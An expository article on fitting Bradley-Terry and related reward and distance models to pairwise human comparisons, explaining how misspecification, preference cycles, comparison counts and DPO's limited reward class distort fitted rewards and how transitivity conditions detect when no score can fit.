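# Fitting Reward and Distance Models to Pairwise Human Comparisons, and Detecting When They Do Not Fit

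## Comparisons, scores and distances

Pairwise comparison is a method of measuring qualities for which no instrument exists, such as the taste of a food or the helpfulness of an answer. People repeatedly choose between two items, and a statistical model turns their choices into numbers. Psychologists and statisticians have used the method since the 1920s, and it now has a large role in training chatbots. People choose between two answers, and a learner (the program that fits the model) adjusts the numbers to match the choices as closely as the model allows.

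A *preference comparison* is a judgment of which of two options is better. Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to get red wine out of a wool jumper and receives two answers. Answer A is two sentences long and recommends blotting with cold water. Answer B is a page long, covers five fabrics and recommends a hot wash. The user picks A or B, and the learner receives only that choice.

A *triplet comparison* is a judgment of which of two items is more similar to a third, the reference item. If the reference is a photograph of a husky and the other two items are photographs of a wolf and a poodle, many people would pick the wolf for its looks, but someone thinking about pets might well pick the poodle.

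The learner uses preference comparisons to estimate a *score*, or *reward*, which is one number per option. It uses triplet comparisons to estimate a distance, which is one number per pair of items.

### Why ask for comparisons

People can pick the better of two things without agreeing on a scale. They could instead rate each thing, say from 1 to 5, but people use such scales differently. According to *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017), the scale can vary substantially between participants even after careful training, and within one participant from one day to another.

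Two ratings can be turned into a comparison by checking which is higher, but asking people to compare directly can be more accurate. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) reports seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each task had 100 participants, randomly assigned either to give numbers or to compare pairs. Direct comparisons had fewer errors than comparisons derived from the numbers on all seven tasks, so people evidently do not compare two things by first scoring each one. For distances between cities, the error rate was 17% for direct comparisons and 46% for derived ones. For areas of circles, the rates were 6% and 18%. The difference was small for advertising taglines, at 29% and 31%, but these have no right answer, so "error" meant disagreement between people. Comparing was also faster, with a median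 of 144 seconds on a spelling task, against 525 for scoring.

Each comparison yields only one bit, though, so lower noise per answer does not guarantee a more accurate estimate. Shah and colleagues also bounded the worst-case error of the best possible estimator. This error shrinks at the same rate under both methods as answers accumulate, so comparisons are more accurate only if their noise is low enough. The bounds are too loose to determine exactly how low. Shah and colleagues advise trying both methods first on a few items with known answers.

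Two recent studies also found that people agree more when they compare items than when they rate them. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings by comparing and by rating them, with five experts for each category of painting. Agreement between experts, on a statistic that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Each expert made far more comparisons than ratings, which could by itself make the rankings more consistent, but agreement was still higher for comparisons in a control that equalised the number of judgments. Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, found comparisons faster on average and more consistent between people, though with only eight raters.

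Comparisons cannot supply an absolute level. They can rank 50 paintings without showing whether any of them is good. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the ratings on which experts agreed most to tie the ranking to a 1–5 scale.

### From scores to probabilities

People do not always give the same answer to the same question, so the models deal in probabilities. The *comparison probability*, P(A over B), is the probability that a person chooses A over B. If ties are not allowed, P(B over A) is 1 minus that number. A *link function* is the increasing function that converts the difference between two scores into a comparison probability. The *Bradley-Terry model* uses the logistic function. Writing s(A) for the score of A:

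P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

If A's score exceeds B's by 1, the model predicts that people will pick A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. A gap of 0 gives 0.50 and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. Only the gap enters the formula, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change the probabilities, and a score of 4 has no meaning on its own. Older texts use positive "strengths" for the same model, where the probability of picking A is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths, and the score is the logarithm of the strength.

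The psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), had reached a close relative by another road. He began from the fact that one observer, shown the same two handwriting samples on different days, does not always prefer the same one. He inferred that the impression a sample makes fluctuates around a most common value, and he took that value as the sample's score. On each occasion the observer picks whichever sample makes the stronger impression at that moment. Thurstone defined the scale so that the fluctuations follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. In the simplest version, which he labelled Case V, every item fluctuates equally, and the fluctuations of the two items are independent. With the size of the fluctuation (its standard deviation) as the unit:

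P(A over B) = Φ((s(A) − s(B)) / √2)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and √2 appears because each judgment compares two fluctuating impressions. A gap of 1 now gives 0.76, which does not conflict with the 0.73 computed above because the Bradley-Terry model uses different units. On Thurstone's scale, a gap of about 0.87 gives 0.73. With the units matched, the two curves nearly coincide. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, report that the fitted models are usually very similar in practice.

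The logistic version is about as old. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published it in 1928 to rate chess players in tournaments where not everybody plays everybody, and applied it to the New York tournament of 1924. According to Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928*, the field was then mostly inactive for about 25 years, and the statisticians who revived it in the 1950s may not have known of Zermelo's paper. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model again in 1952. Bradley (1982) recalls in *Paired Comparisons* that his interest came from taste testing, where tasters tire quickly and judge better with few samples in front of them. Elo chess ratings are based on the same model.

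In both versions, a score gap measures how reliably people choose one option over the other, not how strongly they prefer it. If everyone slightly prefers the answer without a typing error, the gap between the two answers is huge. This is one reason to ask about strength of preference directly, and *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proposes asking what people would be willing to pay. The paper also acknowledges that annotators are often unsure how to put a number on an example.

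### What a single score rules out

With n options there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and in principle each pair could have a comparison probability unrelated to the others. The Bradley-Terry model has only n − 1 free parameters, because the zero point of the n scores is arbitrary. With ten options, nine parameters determine all 45 comparison probabilities. If the score gap from A to B is 1 and the gap from B to C is 1, then the gap from A to C is 2 and P(A over C) has to be 0.88 under the model, but people may choose A over C at a different rate.

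The restriction also makes the model useful, because it lets answers about some pairs inform predictions about others. Bradley works through a taste test of four variants of one product with 372 judgments, in which nobody compared the third variant with the fourth. The fitted strengths are 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143. The model's estimated probability that a taster would choose the third over the fourth is therefore 0.229 / (0.229 + 0.143) = 0.62, based entirely on comparisons involving the first or second variant.

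The *comparison graph* shows which of these inferences are possible. Its points are the options, and its edges join the pairs that people compared. In the taste test it has four points and five edges. If the graph falls into two parts with no edge between them, adding the same amount to every score in one part does not change the fit, so the data do not determine how an option in one part ranks against an option in the other.

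A model is *misspecified* when no setting of its parameters reproduces the true comparison probabilities. The standard example is rock, paper, scissors, which *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) also uses. Paper beats rock, scissors beat paper and rock beats scissors, so to match these results each object would have to score higher than itself. More data does not help, and maximum-likelihood fitting, which searches for the scores that make the observed answers most probable, can still return three scores.

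In *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone granted that the unit of his law is "frankly subjective" but stressed that the law provides "formal checks of internal consistency". These checks are possible because there are more observed proportions than scores to explain them.

### Where the fitted reward goes

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the fitted reward becomes the target of further training. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a loop with two phases. First, people compare samples of the system's behaviour, and the learner fits a reward model to their answers, most often with the Bradley-Terry formula. Then a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the system to increase the predicted reward, and the loop can repeat with new samples. For a chatbot, the reward model is typically a neural network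 that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, so it can score answers that no person has seen. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that a reward fitted to predict comparisons may do so tolerably but still lead to poor behaviour when training uses it to steer the system.

### Distances and the word "non-metric"

Similarity needs a different kind of number. A *metric* is a distance d that obeys these rules for any items x, y and z:

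- d(x, y) is never negative, and it is zero only if x and y are the same item;
- d(x, y) = d(y, x), which is symmetry;
- d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z), the triangle inequality: a detour through y cannot be shorter than the direct route.

If the husky is 1 from the wolf and the wolf is 3 from the poodle, then the husky is at most 4 from the poodle. A link function can connect distances to triplet comparisons much as it connects scores to preferences. The probability of picking the wolf rather than the poodle as more like the husky then rises with d(husky, poodle) minus d(husky, wolf).

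*Non-metric structure* is a systematic pattern in judgments that no single score (for preferences) or no metric (for similarity) can reproduce. For preferences, an example is the rock, paper, scissors pattern. For similarity, suppose a person consistently judges the husky closer to the wolf than to the poodle, the poodle closer to the husky than to the wolf, and the wolf closer to the poodle than to the husky. Because distances in a metric are symmetric, the husky–wolf distance would have to be smaller than the husky–poodle distance, the husky–poodle distance smaller than the wolf–poodle distance, and the wolf–poodle distance smaller than the husky–wolf distance, which is impossible.

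The word "non-metric" has an older and quite different meaning in *non-metric multidimensional scaling*, a technique that places items on a map so that similar items lie close together. There it means that the technique uses only the order of the dissimilarities (this pair is less alike than that pair) and ignores their sizes. The map normally has ordinary straight-line distances, which satisfy every rule above, so a good result from non-metric scaling is not evidence of non-metric structure in the judgments.

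### Noise, a wrong model and disagreement

Suppose 73 of 100 answers favour A over B. One wavering person may have given all 100 answers, or 73 people may firmly prefer A while 27 firmly prefer B. Because the counts are the same, a Bradley-Terry fit to this pair returns a gap of 1 in both cases.

Random noise can also make preferences look cyclic. If a person has no preference among three options and judges each pair once at random, two of the eight equally likely sets of answers form a cycle, so a cycle appears a quarter of the time. Repeating the questions corrects this, because the observed proportions approach one half.

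Repeating comparisons does not remove the errors caused by a wrong model, and these errors can be much subtler than a cycle. *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, on Thurstone's law, includes an example with three specimens whose impressions fluctuate by different amounts. People prefer B to A 71% of the time and C to B 71% of the time, although one score gap is 1.5 times the other. Case V assumes equal fluctuations, so it would make the gaps equal and predict that people prefer C to A about 87% of the time. The true figure in the example is about 85%, a difference that a small data set would not show. In Bradley's experience with food and consumer tests, the logistic model usually fits well. Where it failed, he often found that one or more of the products had a characteristic the others lacked.

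When people disagree, the data need to record who gave each answer. Bradley reproduces a small test in which two judges compared roast pork from pigs on three diets, five times per pair. The first judge chose diet 1 in one of its ten comparisons, and the second chose it in seven. Fitted to each judge separately, the model gives a probability of 0.10 that the first judge prefers diet 1 to diet 2, and 0.64 that the second does. Fitted to the pooled data, it gives 0.37, which describes neither judge. Ten comparisons per diet per judge is very little data, but pooling would hide the same disagreement in a sample of any size.

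Pooling can also create a pattern that no individual holds. Suppose one person ranks the options A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. A score could fit each person's ranking, but no single score fits the majority preferences, because two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Thurstone recognized this danger in 1927. When he extended his law from one observer to a group, he called the step safe only if the group "is not split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features of the specimens.

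## How a reward model is fitted, and what a wrong model returns

Maximum-likelihood fitting returns scores even when no set of scores could have produced the recorded answers. In that case, the fitted scores depend on which pairs people compared.

### The loss and its gradient

Write σ for the logistic function, so that the model's probability for A over B is σ(s(A) − s(B)). If people answer independently of one another, the probability of the whole data set is the product of the probabilities of the single answers. Learners take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum, and reverse the sign, so that the best scores give the lowest value. This is the Bradley-Terry loss, with one term per comparison:

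L = −Σ log σ(s(winner) − s(loser))

A comparison adds 0.13 to the loss if the model gave the winner a probability of 0.88, and 2.12 if that probability was 0.12.

For one comparison, the derivative of the loss with respect to the winner's score is −(1 − σ(s(winner) − s(loser))), and the derivative with respect to the loser's score is the same number with a plus sign. Gradient descent moves each score a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, so it raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's in proportion to the probability the model gave to the opposite result. An upset therefore moves the scores much more than an expected win does. Elo chess ratings change after each game by the same rule.

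Now add up all the comparisons that involve option i. Let n(i, j) be the number of times people compared i with j, and f(i, j) the fraction of those comparisons that i won:

∂L/∂s(i) = Σⱼ n(i, j) [σ(s(i) − s(j)) − f(i, j)]

At the minimum this is zero for every option, which gives the *score equations* (statisticians call any such derivative a "score", so the name is a coincidence):

Σⱼ n(i, j) σ(s(i) − s(j)) = Σⱼ n(i, j) f(i, j)

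The left side is option i's expected number of wins under the model, and the right side is its observed number. A fit only has to match each option's total wins, not its record against any particular opponent, so a badly wrong model can satisfy every equation.

Each term of the loss has a positive second derivative, σ(1 − σ), in the score gap, so the loss is convex in the scores. The search therefore cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not global.

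### What the comparisons leave open

Only the gaps between scores matter, so software usually fixes the zero point by setting one score, or the average score, to zero. With chatbots, people compare answers to the same prompt, so a different constant could be added to the scores for each prompt without changing the fit. If a reward model gives 4 to an answer about cooking and 1 to an answer about tax, the comparisons do not show that the cooking answer is better.

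The same thing happens whenever the comparison graph splits into separate parts, and even a connected graph does not guarantee finite scores. If option A won all its comparisons, its score equation holds only when its expected number of wins equals its number of comparisons. That requires a win probability of exactly 1, which no finite score gap gives, so the loss keeps falling as A's score rises and the search never converges. Finite scores that minimize the loss exist only if, for every way of dividing the options into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other.

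Even a connected comparison graph can have too few links to estimate some gaps precisely. If people compare ten options only in a chain, the first with the second, the second with the third and so on, then the estimated gap between the ends is the sum of nine estimated gaps, and its sampling variance is the sum of their variances. A few direct comparisons between distant options would reduce that variance considerably.

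### Sharing information across prompts

Chess has few players and many games, but *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that in RLHF the number of prompt-answer pairs is comparable to the number of comparisons, so many answers appear only once or twice. A model with a free score for every answer would have to be fitted to thousands of small, disconnected comparison graphs, many of them containing an answer that never lost.

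A reward model avoids this by computing all the scores from one set of weights. In the simplest case the reward is a weighted sum of features, r(x, y) = w · φ(x, y), where x is the prompt, y is the answer and φ is a list of numbers that the network computes from both. The gradient step for one comparison is then

(1 − σ(gap)) × (φ(x, winner) − φ(x, loser))

When the user with the stained jumper picks the two-sentence answer over the page-long one, the training step raises the weights on the features that the short answer has more of, which may include brevity. If so, the step also raises the predicted reward of brief answers about tax returns, which nobody has compared. In a deeper network, the features also change during training, but one comparison still affects the predicted rewards of other answers in the same way.

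Shared weights make up for missing links in the comparison graph by relying on an assumption about which features matter, but the training pairs still have to vary in those features. If the two answers in every training pair are equally polite, the comparisons cannot determine the weight on politeness. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) defines a measure of this called connectivity. For any two reward functions the model could represent, the mean squared difference between their predicted reward gaps can be calculated on the training pairs and on the test pairs. Connectivity is the smallest possible ratio of the training value to the test value. If it is near zero, two reward functions can predict nearly the same gaps on the training pairs but different gaps on the test pairs. When every option has its own free score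 and the test covers all pairs evenly, connectivity reduces to a standard measure of how well connected the comparison graph is. The paper's bound on the squared error of the fitted gaps is inversely proportional to connectivity.

Pukdee and colleagues tried the idea on four public preference data sets, training a linear reward on top of a fixed language model with 10,000 comparisons from each. They tested all four rewards on comparisons from UltraFeedback, a general instruction-following data set. Training on UltraFeedback gave 82.2% accuracy. SHP, the data set with the highest connectivity to the test, gave 78.4%, and two safety-oriented sets with much lower connectivity, PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF, gave 74.8% and 74.0%. Four data sets provide limited evidence, and PKU-SafeRLHF did slightly better than HH-RLHF despite having about a quarter of its connectivity. Pukdee and colleagues attribute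 UltraFeedback's lead over SHP to larger gaps between its scores, which an estimation error is less likely to reverse.

### When a score fits exactly

All of this concerns how precisely a learner can estimate the scores, assuming that the right scores exist. Pukdee and colleagues also give a condition for their existence. They treat the data as a distribution over records, each made up of a prompt, a winner and a loser. Let P(x, y, z) be the probability of a record in which y beats z on prompt x. A Bradley-Terry model reproduces the comparison probabilities if and only if there is a positive number h(x, y) for each answer such that, for every pair that people compare,

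P(x, y, z) / P(x, z, y) = h(x, y) / h(x, z)

The left side is the odds that y beats z. Under the Bradley-Terry model these odds are exp(s(y) − s(z)), which is exp(s(y)) divided by exp(s(z)), so h is the exponential of the score. Conversely, given such an h, its logarithm gives the scores. The factorization condition therefore requires the odds for each pair to be a ratio of two numbers, one for each member.

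One way of collecting data guarantees the condition. If a process draws the winner from one distribution and the loser from another, independently given the prompt, then a Bradley-Terry model fits exactly, and the score of an answer is

s(x, y) = log(p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x))

where p₊ is the distribution of winners and p₋ the distribution of losers. An answer that makes up 3% of the winners and 1% of the losers gets a score of log 3, about 1.1. Developers can arrange this by having one system write good answers and another write bad ones. The fit is then exact, but the score measures how strongly an answer resembles the output of the good system, which need not be what people would prefer.

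Conversely, if a Bradley-Terry model fits, some process with independent winners and losers would give the same comparison probabilities, but the real process may be quite different. For example, if people only ever compare two options with each other, the model fits any win rate between 0 and 1, even though the winner's identity completely determines the loser's. Pukdee and colleagues suggest treating strong dependence as a sign of possible misspecification, for example when someone produces the winning answer by editing the losing one. Dependence alone can't show whether the model fits.

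### The nearest available model

If no scores satisfy the condition, the fit returns the closest comparison probabilities that scores can produce, for a particular meaning of "closest". Take one pair, with true probability p and fitted probability q. With unlimited data the average loss per comparison of that pair is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

KL(p ‖ q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

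H(p) is the entropy of the answers, a measure of how unpredictable they are, and no choice of scores affects it. KL is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. Summing over pairs, the learner minimises

Σ n(i, j) KL(p(i, j) ‖ q(i, j))

Pukdee and colleagues prove that the fit recovers the KL projection of people's actual comparison probabilities onto the set the model can represent. This is the point in that set with the smallest KL divergence from those probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often people compared it. If the model is right, it can match the probabilities for all compared pairs at once, so with enough data the weights make no difference on those pairs. If the model is wrong, reducing the error on one pair increases it on another, and the weights determine which pair is fitted less closely.

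### A cycle under different counts

If option A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time, the odds are 7/3 for each pair. Under the factorization condition, the odds around this loop must multiply to 1, because every h appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator. Here they multiply to about 12.7, so no scores can reproduce these probabilities.

Write p, q and r for the fitted probabilities of A over B, B over C and C over A, and n₁, n₂ and n₃ for the numbers of comparisons of those pairs. The score equation for A is

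n₁ p + n₃ (1 − r) = 0.7 n₁ + 0.3 n₃

which rearranges to n₁(0.7 − p) = n₃(0.7 − r). The equations for B and C have the same form, so together they require

n₁(0.7 − p) = n₂(0.7 − q) = n₃(0.7 − r)

The fitted probabilities must also come from scores, and the three gaps s(A) − s(B), s(B) − s(C) and s(C) − s(A) add up to zero. In terms of log-odds:

log(p/(1 − p)) + log(q/(1 − q)) + log(r/(1 − r)) = 0

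When the counts are equal, the first line makes p, q and r equal, and the second then makes them all 0.5. The three scores are identical, as they would be if people chose at random.

Now let the counts be in the ratio 8:1:1, with most comparisons between A and B. The first line makes q equal to r. If g is the gap from A to B, each of the other two gaps is −g/2, and one equation remains:

8(0.7 − σ(g)) = 0.7 − σ(−g/2)

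Its solution is g ≈ 0.683. With B's score set to zero, C scores about 0.34 and A about 0.68, so the model ranks A first, C second and B last. Moving the 8 to the pair B–C puts B first, A second and C last.

| | True | Counts 1:1:1 | Counts 8:1:1 | Counts 1:8:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(A over B) | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.664 | 0.415 |
| P(B over C) | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.415 | 0.664 |
| P(C over A) | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.415 | 0.415 |
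| Ranking | none | three-way tie | A, C, B | B, A, C |

People's preferences are the same in every column, and collecting a million more comparisons in the same proportions would not change the fitted values. The model is nearly right about the pair compared most often, with an error of 0.036. For each of the other pairs, the error is eight times as large and the model predicts the wrong preference. Training a chatbot on the reward fitted to the 8:1:1 data would push it towards A, while training it on a reward fitted mostly to comparisons of B and C would push it towards B.

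The misfit is hard to detect from the training loss. On the 8:1:1 data, the loss averages 0.646 per comparison, against 0.693 for random guessing and 0.611 for a model that uses the true probabilities, so the fitted model appears to have learned something real. Its scores predict 62% of new answers correctly if the new pairs come in the same proportions, but only 43% if the pairs are drawn evenly, which is worse than random guessing. A statistical test that compares observed and fitted proportions for each pair would reveal the misfit, provided the data include enough repeated comparisons of the two rare pairs.

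Data that otherwise fit well can also contain a cycle that leaves the fitted scores unchanged. If A gains ten wins over B, B gains ten over C and C gains ten over A, with the number of comparisons unchanged, then every option gains ten wins and loses ten, so the totals in the score equations and the fitted scores stay the same. Pukdee and colleagues tested this with 16 items. They took comparison probabilities that followed a Bradley-Terry model, made a second version by adding cycles of this kind, and trained a small neural network on samples from each version. After 131,072 comparisons, the typical error in the learned rewards was small in both cases (0.10 without the cycles and 0.07 with them), but the average error in the predicted probabilities was 2.8 percentage points without the cycles and 6.6 with them. More data had nearly removed the error in the scores but could not remove the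 error that the cycles added to the probabilities.

### Equal counts give the Borda order

When people compare all pairs equally often, the score equations determine the ranking in a simple way. Suppose there are m options and unlimited answers. The equal counts cancel, and the equation for option i becomes

Σ σ(s(i) − s(j)) = Σ p(i, j), summing over all j other than i

The right side is m − 1 times the option's average win rate against the others. Now define a function of a single number t:

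F(t) = Σ σ(t − s(j)), summing over all j

Here the sum includes option i itself, which contributes σ(0) = ½ when t = s(i). So F(s(i)) equals ½ plus the right side of the equation. F is the same function for every option and always increases with t, so one option has a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher average win rate.

Ranking by average win rate is a voting rule called the *Borda count*. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves the result for answers pooled from people who disagree, and credits Rajkumar and Agarwal (2014) with similar earlier findings. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a shorter version of the proof.

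The Borda order can contradict the majority even when there is no cycle. Say 60 people rank three answers A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A. Then 60% prefer A to B, and 60% prefer A to C. But A's average win rate is 0.6 and B's is 0.7, because B wins 40% of the time against A and always against C. A Bradley-Terry fit with equal numbers of comparisons for each pair therefore puts B first. It wrongly predicts that about 58% of people prefer B to A, when only 40% do. Whether ranking B first is also a defect depends on the purpose. B is nobody's last choice, and A is the last choice of 40 people, so some would call B the better compromise.

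*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) stresses that the Borda result holds in the limit of infinitely many comparisons, with a reward class that can give any score to any answer. Real learners have a sparse sample and a network with shared weights. Unequal comparison counts alone can break the result. In the 70% cycle, all three options have an average win rate of one half, so the Borda count ties them, but the model fitted to comparisons in an 8:1:1 ratio ranks them A, C, B.

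### Too small a class of rewards

A fit can go wrong in much the same way even if people's answers follow a Bradley-Terry model exactly, because the learner may be unable to represent the right scores. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) analyses DPO, a widely used method where this happens.

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. In ordinary RLHF, the second phase looks for a policy, meaning a probability π(y | x) for each answer y to each prompt x, that earns a high reward without moving far from the starting policy π₀. A parameter β sets the penalty for moving. If every possible policy is available, the best one is proportional to π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving for the reward gives

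r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + a constant for each prompt

The constants cancel in every gap. DPO therefore puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss as an implicit reward and adjusts the policy directly.

The derivation assumes that the model can represent every policy. But a language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and answers, so it can express only a small subset of all rewards as implicit rewards, and this subset generally excludes the true reward. Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO then returns the KL projection of the true reward onto that subset, again weighted by how often each pair appears in the data.

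Their example has three answers with true rewards 1, 2 and 0, so people tend to prefer the second answer to the first and the first to the third. The policy has one parameter θ and gives the answers probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely and the average reward is 1. With β = 1, the implicit rewards are θ, −θ and 0. The third answer's implicit reward is always halfway between the other two, so the policy can rank the first answer above the third only by ranking the second below the third.

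With 50 comparisons of the first and third answers and 5 of each of the other two pairs, DPO mostly fits the preference for the first over the third. It ends at θ = 0.40, where the three answers have probabilities of 0.47, 0.21 and 0.32. The second answer, which is the best, has become the least likely, and the average reward has fallen to 0.895. With 10 comparisons of each pair, DPO ends at θ = −0.43, the best answer has a probability of 0.48, and the average reward rises to 1.17.

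The fit depends on the counts here, as it did for the 70% cycle, but for a different reason. These answers have no non-metric structure, since the scores 1, 2 and 0 reproduce every comparison probability. Given enough data, a learner with a free score for each answer would recover those scores from either set of counts. The 70% cycle could not be fitted even with a free score for each option, which was already the largest class possible. A bigger network can fix a reward class that is too small, but it cannot fit a cycle as long as it outputs one score per answer.

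Gopalan and colleagues' fix, AuxDPO, leaves the form of the policy unchanged and enlarges the class of rewards. It gives every answer in the training data an extra number δ, and adds the winner's δ minus the loser's to the gap in the loss. Without a restriction, the δ values could fit all the comparisons and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore penalises any δ that, treated as a reward, would move the policy away from its starting point. In the example, this means δ must be equal for the first and second answers. The true rewards (1, 2, 0) then split into an implicit reward of (−0.5, 0.5, 0) and a δ of (1.5, 1.5, 0), which gives θ = −0.5. AuxDPO reached that value with both sets of counts, for an average reward of 1.20.

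Gopalan and colleagues compared the methods on three small open language models and two benchmarks, training on either part of the benchmark or UltraFeedback. AuxDPO raised accuracy more than DPO did in all twelve combinations of model, benchmark and training data, though another variant, IPO, beat both in one. The differences were often large. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with ten options each, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 answered 25.4% correctly before training. After training on UltraFeedback, it scored 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. After training on part of MMLU-Pro itself, it scored 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. AuxDPO also needed more memory, about 82 GiB on most of the processors compared with 29 GiB for DPO.

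These results are better evidence that AuxDPO works than that the proposed explanation is correct. Its free number for each training answer could also help by absorbing mislabelled comparisons, which is unrelated to the size of the reward class. Gopalan and colleagues do report a marked advantage for AuxDPO when training could change only a small part of the network, which supports the explanation because the class of rewards is smallest there. Their theory covers policies that stay close to the starting point. Their claim that two-stage RLHF avoids the failure assumes that the first stage produces an accurate reward, but a separate reward model is also a network with a limited class of rewards.

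## When preferences can be explained by a single score

A larger network can represent more reward functions, but it does not help if no set of scores could produce people's comparison probabilities. Anyone who knows those probabilities can check this without fitting a model. The answer depends on what the scores must do. Scoring the majority's choice higher in every pair is a much easier requirement to meet than reproducing every probability from the differences between scores.

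### From weak transitivity to additivity

Take three options for which P(A over B) and P(B over C) are both at least 1/2. The following conditions restrict how people then choose between A and C, and each is stricter than the one above it:

- *Weak stochastic transitivity*: P(A over C) ≥ 1/2.
- *Moderate stochastic transitivity*: P(A over C) ≥ the smaller of P(A over B) and P(B over C).
- *Strong stochastic transitivity*: P(A over C) ≥ the larger of P(A over B) and P(B over C).
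- *Additivity*: there are scores s and one increasing function F such that P(A over B) = F(s(A) − s(B)) for every pair.

Additivity implies strong transitivity because the gap from A to C is the sum of two nonnegative gaps, so it is at least as large as either.

The Bradley-Terry model assumes additivity and fixes F as the logistic function. Under this model, P(A over B) and P(B over C) determine P(A over C) exactly, because their odds multiply. If P(A over B) is 0.80 and P(B over C) is 0.60, the odds are 4 and 1.5, so the odds of A over C must be 6, a probability of about 0.86. For the same two probabilities, weak transitivity requires only that P(A over C) be at least 0.50, moderate transitivity at least 0.60, and strong transitivity at least 0.80.

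*Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) explains how each transitivity condition relates to scores when people compare every pair. Strong transitivity holds exactly when one score per option determines all the comparison probabilities, through some function that rises with the chosen option's score and falls with the other's. That function need not depend only on the difference between the scores. Under weak or moderate transitivity, one score per option still determines which option the majority prefers, but the size of the majority also depends on how hard the two options are to compare. This leads to models that divide the score difference by a distance between the options.

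The conditions differ in how much they exclude. Si's geometry implies that three comparison probabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1 satisfy weak transitivity 75% of the time, moderate transitivity 50% and strong transitivity 25%. They satisfy the Bradley-Terry model exactly with probability zero.

### Scores that get every majority right

Leaving ties aside, a score that agrees with the majority on every compared pair exists exactly when there is no preference cycle.

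If the preferences contain a cycle, no single score can explain them, because the scores would have to fall at every step around the cycle and still return to their starting value. If there is no cycle, we can start at any option and repeatedly move to one that beats it. We can never revisit an option, so we must end at one that nothing beats. We give that option the highest score, remove it, and repeat with the rest. Every option then scores higher than all the options it beats.

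When there are ties, a single score may not explain people's preferences even if those preferences contain no cycle. Suppose people are evenly split between A and B and between B and C, but prefer A to C. Giving tied options equal scores would make A and C equal too.

When people have compared every pair and there are no ties, checking every triple is enough to rule out cycles. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If A beats C, then A, C and D form a cycle of three, and if C beats A, then A, B and C do. Longer cycles can be shortened in the same way, so having no cycles of three is equivalent to weak stochastic transitivity. If some pairs are missing, a cycle of four can exist without any cycle of three.

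Few patterns of majorities pass this check when there are many options. As Si notes, n options have n! possible rankings, but the majorities can form 2 to the power n(n − 1)/2 patterns. For three options, 6 of the 8 patterns are free of cycles. For five, 120 of 1,024 are, and for ten, about one in ten million. If the majorities over ten options contain no cycle, chance is a very poor explanation.

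### Scores that reproduce every probability

The log-odds of A over B are ℓ(A, B) = log(P(A over B) / P(B over A)), so ℓ(B, A) = −ℓ(A, B). The Bradley-Terry model requires ℓ(A, B) = s(A) − s(B) for every compared pair, where s(A) and s(B) are the options' scores. If no probability is 0 or 1, such scores exist exactly when the log-odds sum to zero around every loop in the comparison graph. A loop is any route through compared pairs that returns to its start, regardless of which options win along the way.

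If the scores exist, the sum around a loop such as A, B, C is

(s(A) − s(B)) + (s(B) − s(C)) + (s(C) − s(A)) = 0

Conversely, suppose every loop sums to zero. Pick one option, R, and give it a score of 0. For any other option X, let s(X) be the sum of the log-odds along a path of compared pairs from X to R. Every such path gives the same sum, because going out along one path and back along another makes a loop, which sums to zero. For any compared pair X and Y, one path from X to R starts with the step to Y, so s(X) = ℓ(X, Y) + s(Y), which is the required equation. If the comparison graph has several separate parts, the same construction works in each.

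This is Pukdee and colleagues' factorization condition, written using only addition. It also works for other link functions if the inverse of the link replaces the log-odds. For Thurstone's Case V, the terms to add are values of Φ⁻¹(P).

When all pairs have been compared, checking triangles is again enough, because adding and subtracting ℓ(A, C) splits the sum around A, B, C, D into one sum around A, B, C and another around A, C, D. The requirement is still demanding, since with ten options people's choices must satisfy 36 independent equations, one for each pair beyond the nine that determine the scores.

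Bradley-Terry scores can fit any choice probabilities if the comparison graph has no loops. For example, if people compare ten options only in a chain, the scores can reproduce any set of probabilities between neighbours, regardless of how people would choose between options that aren't neighbours, so a perfect fit to such data is not evidence for the model.

### Transitive preferences that break the model

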